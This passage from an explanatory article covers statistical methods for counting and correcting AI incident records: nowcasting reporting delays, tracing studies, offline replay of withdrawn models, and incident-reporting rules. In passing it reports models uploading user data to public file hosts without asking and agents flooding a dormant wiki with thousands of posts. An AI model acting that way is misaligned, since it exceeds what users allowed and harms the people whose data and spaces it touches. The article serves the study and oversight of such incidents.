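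From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but testing for it required mileage data, and most AI systems have no equivalent figure. Pan and colleagues list "exposure is rarely recorded" among the main obstacles to measuring AI reliability, and recommend that registries publish the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls. They consider a registry of incidents involving AI agents useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates.

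The incident count also depends on how editors group events into entries. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports of crashes involving the same car model often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them, and that some investigations group many crashes together. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. One entry may therefore represent one event or thousands, and an analyst comparing versions may be unable to tell which version was involved.

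If two lists cover the same kind of incident, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a press-based list has 40 crashes and a regulator's list has 60, with 20 on both. The press list contains a third of the regulator's crashes. If it also contains a third of all crashes, the total is 120, of which 40 appear on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, because a severe crash is more likely to reach both lists.

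### Incidents that surface late

After an operator withdraws a system, its incident count can still grow even though its exposure no longer does. An early analysis will therefore tend to underestimate the incident rate.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six sets of incidents in which its models had misbehaved (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one set, models had uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026. The public learned of these uploads about eleven and eight months later, so anyone who analyzed the public record in June 2026 would have missed both. Another case concerned the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra replaced at the top of OpenAI's range in the month of the disclosure.

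Sometimes outsiders find an incident first. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company calls the episode the "wiki incident", but a different counting rule could treat it as thousands of incidents.

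OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other companies will take longer. These targets should shorten the delay between an internal report and publication, but not the time it takes someone to notice an incident.

#### Correcting for the delay

The standard correction divides the number of known incidents by the share that would normally have surfaced by now. Let $n_t$ be the number of known incidents that happened in month $t$, let $a$ be the date of the analysis, and let $F(d)$ be the probability that an incident surfaces within a time $d$. The estimated total is

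$$\hat N_t = \frac{n_t}{F(a-t)}.$$

Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate a nowcast. Suppose an operator withdraws a chatbot at the end of June and an analyst examines its record a month later.

| Month of incident | Incidents known at the end of July | Share that normally surfaces by then | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| May | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| June | 3 | 30% | 10 |

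The corrected counts show no improvement in the chatbot before the operator withdrew it, although the raw counts suggest it was improving quickly. The correction raises the total from 17 to 30. The June estimate is fragile because one more report would raise it by 3.3.

The analyst has to estimate $F$ from older incidents that have had time to surface, because the delays seen so far in a new record are misleadingly short. If half of all incidents surface within a month and the other half after a year, then six months into the record every known delay will be under a month. Delays differ greatly between kinds of incident. Abraham and colleagues, whose method includes a correction of this type, report a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

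A withdrawal can change how long incidents take to surface. If it leads to an investigation that finds every June incident by the end of July, the true number for June is 3, and the correction more than triples it. If customers stop complaining once the product is withdrawn, perhaps only 15% of June's incidents will have surfaced by then, and the true number is 20. An analyst could check for such a change by comparing delays before and after earlier withdrawals. The correction also leaves out incidents that will never surface, and a count of zero stays at zero.

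### Tracing studies

Medical researchers sometimes deal with missing follow-up by running a tracing study. They select some of the patients lost to follow-up, contact them or their doctors, and record what has happened since. This gives the researchers data on lost patients, where reweighting and sensitivity analysis rely on assumptions.

Lawless and Cook treat loss to follow-up as a change of state, after which a person remains at risk but out of sight. To estimate the failure rate in that state, they give each traced person a weight of one divided by the probability of being traced:

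$$\hat\lambda^{\text{lost}}(t) = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,d_i(t)/\pi_i}{\sum_i R_i\,Y_i(t)/\pi_i}.$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if researchers traced person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of tracing that person. $Y_i(t)$ is 1 if the person was lost before time $t$ and had not yet failed, and $d_i(t)$ is 1 if such a person failed at time $t$. Combining this rate with the rates of failure and loss among those still under observation gives an estimate for everyone.

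The same calculation works for customers who stop sending reports but keep the system running. In the fleet of 100 from the previous section, 10 deployments had an incident in month 1, and 6 of the 60 still under observation had one in month 2. Suppose the other 30 kept running but stopped reporting. The developer picks 10 of them at random, obtains their logs and finds that 4 had an incident in month 2. Each traced deployment represents three, so an estimated 12 of the 30 had an incident that month. Adding these to the 10 and 6 already observed gives an estimated 28% of the fleet with an incident within two months.

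Without tracing, the figure could have been from 16% to 46%, and assuming independence would have given 19%. With only ten logs, the 95% interval is still wide, from roughly 20% to 38%. But the developer can now estimate how much worse the silent deployments were instead of assuming a sensitivity ratio.

#### How many to trace

Lawless and Cook simulated groups of 1,000 people, 80% of whom would fail by the end of the study if nobody were lost to follow-up. An unobserved trait affected both failure and loss. When 40% were lost and a quarter of those were traced, the weighted estimates were very close to the truth on average, while the standard estimates, which ignored the tracing data, were biased.

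Detecting a difference between the people lost to follow-up and the others took more tracing. The table shows how often a test detected it when people at higher risk were more likely to be lost.

| Share lost to follow-up | A quarter of them traced | Three-quarters traced |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 54% |
| 40% | 49% | 86% |
| 60% | 72% | 96% |

With 400 people lost to follow-up and about 100 of them traced, the test missed the difference about half the time. Concentrating on people lost early raised the detection rate only slightly, from 49% to 54%. Few AI fleets have 1,000 separately managed deployments, so a tracing study that finds no significant difference would be weak evidence that the loss did not bias the estimated incident rate.

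#### The lupus cohort

Lawless and Cook also analyzed data from the Toronto lupus clinic. In September 1991, its cohort had 623 patients, of whom 243 had not visited for at least 18 months and were not known to have died. By the end of 1992, researchers had traced 170 of these 243 and found that 24 had died.

Overall, the death rate after loss to follow-up was nearly the same as before it, with a ratio of 1.02 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.65). But the ratio differed between patients lost early and late. In a model that allowed for the time between joining the clinic and being lost, the ratio started at 0.54 and rose by 17% per year, passing 1 after about four years and reaching 2.6 after ten. The starting value is uncertain, since its interval extends to 1.11, but the increase with time is clearer (p = 0.005).

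Customers of an AI product who stop reporting in the first week may have barely used it, while those who stop after a year may have had a serious problem. A developer should compare customers who stop reporting both overall and by how long they had been customers.

The result also depends on the 73 lost patients whom nobody traced. Lawless and Cook assume that the traced patients were a random sample of those lost, which the data can't confirm. Among the traced patients, 14% had died. The share among all 243 lost patients could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 73 had died, to 40%, if all of them had.

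### A proposal: running the withdrawn system again

Tracing works for a deployment that has stopped reporting, but a withdrawn deployment has no later incidents to find. Unlike doctors, an AI developer can restart the withdrawn version. The two designs below are proposals by analogy with tracing, not established methods.

#### Offline replay

A developer could run the withdrawn model on logged requests, in a closed environment where its answers reach no users. Requests that arrived after the withdrawal would be the most useful, because they come from the months missing from the model's incident record. The developer would draw a random sample of them, run both the withdrawn model and its replacement on it, and have reviewers label harmful answers without knowing which model produced them.

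Suppose that, on 20,000 requests, reviewers find 30 harmful answers from the withdrawn version and 10 from its replacement. The ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 6.1. If the replacement has 0.02 incidents per 1,000 sessions in real use, the withdrawn version would have had about 0.06. The uncertainty in the ratio alone gives a range of 0.03 to 0.12. This assumes that a harmful answer from either version is equally likely to lead to an incident.

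Replay has an advantage over red-team tests because it uses real requests instead of ones that testers invent. It could even give some information about a version that never entered service, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

The main weakness of replaying logs is that users react to what a system does. If the withdrawn version answers the first message differently, the logged second message may no longer make sense. With an AI agent, the developer would also have to simulate the websites and files that the agent changes. If a robot brakes later than the one that recorded the log, the recorded images soon stop matching what its cameras would have seen.

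Replaying requests offline doesn't reveal slow harms, such as emotional reliance on the withdrawn GPT-4o version. Replay therefore seems best suited to harms visible in a single answer or action, such as dangerous instructions or an attempt to delete a database. Requests collected after a withdrawal may also not represent the withdrawn system's users, because those who left no longer send any.

#### A small supervised deployment

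The developer could instead keep a few randomly chosen deployments in service under close supervision, which would restore positivity and let real users react to a live system.

Such a small group gives imprecise results. Five deployments observed for three months give 15 deployment-months, and if none has an incident, the 95% upper limit is 0.20 incidents per deployment-month. The supervisor will also prevent some incidents, so the developer would have to record each intervention and judge whether harm would have followed without it. As with randomized withdrawal, this approach is acceptable only if the likely harm is minor or the supervisor can reliably stop it.

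### What reporting rules require

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since added its own law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The table compares the European and Californian rules with two older rules for automated vehicles.

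| Rule | Time limit for reports | Exposure | Version | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Not required | The model involved | At most as part of the response to an incident |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not required | No separate item | Not required |
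| US federal crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | 5 days for severe crashes | No fleet mileage | System version | Not required |
| California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles | 10 days | Yearly report of autonomous miles | No separate item | Not required, but mileage shows when driving stops |

The European time limits come from the code of practice, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled this duty to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

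Of these, only California's testing rules provide data on both incidents and exposure, which is why much of the statistical work on AI reliability uses California data. The federal order covers more of the country, but analysts have to find the mileage elsewhere, often in the companies' own publications. Under SB 53, a developer must report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Analysts can use these reports to count incidents and separate out internal ones, but not to calculate a rate.

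The rules also don't cover most warnings. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European categories, since it involved no clear security breach or measurable harm. Operators may well withdraw systems because of such events, and the warnings would then go unrecorded. European reports also go to the authorities rather than the public, so outside researchers may not see the incidents or the warnings.

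Requiring more detail could make operators less candid. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible for them. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a body that can fine them, and an operator that writes "withdrawn because we expected an injury" creates evidence for a future lawsuit. It may be wiser to make only dates and exposure mandatory, and to collect reasons for withdrawal through a confidential channel, like the voluntary programs that the US aviation regulator runs for pilots and mechanics.

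### The minimum record

Pan and colleagues want field records to link each failure to its exposure, system version, severity and corrective action, and to details such as the tools and memory an agent used. To correct for withdrawals, an operator would need less technical detail but more information about deployments that had no incident.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every deployment, with its start date, even if it never has an incident | Avoiding the truncation found in incident databases |
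| Exposure in each period, daily for systems that may last only days | Calculating rates and measuring how much exposure withdrawals removed |
| The version in use and the date of every patch or restriction | Separating a change in the system from a change in the mix of deployments |
| For each incident, its severity and the dates on which it happened, came to light and entered the record | Modeling withdrawals and correcting for delay |
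| Dated warnings for all deployments, including those that stayed in service | Reweighting the deployments that remain |
| The date and reason observation ended, with separate codes for withdrawal on an incident, withdrawal on a warning, replacement, lapse in reporting and end of study | Choosing the right treatment for each exit, including random signs censoring where it is plausible |
| Logs and contact details after the exit, and the probability of selection for any follow-up | Tracing and offline replay |

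A developer could publish a summary of the full record that gives, for each system version and month, the number of deployments in service, their total exposure, the number of incidents and the number of withdrawals by reason. Outsiders could use this summary to calculate the in-service rate, estimate how much exposure withdrawals removed and find the tipping point. Reweighting requires the history of each deployment, so it would have to be done by someone with the full record, such as a regulator or auditor.
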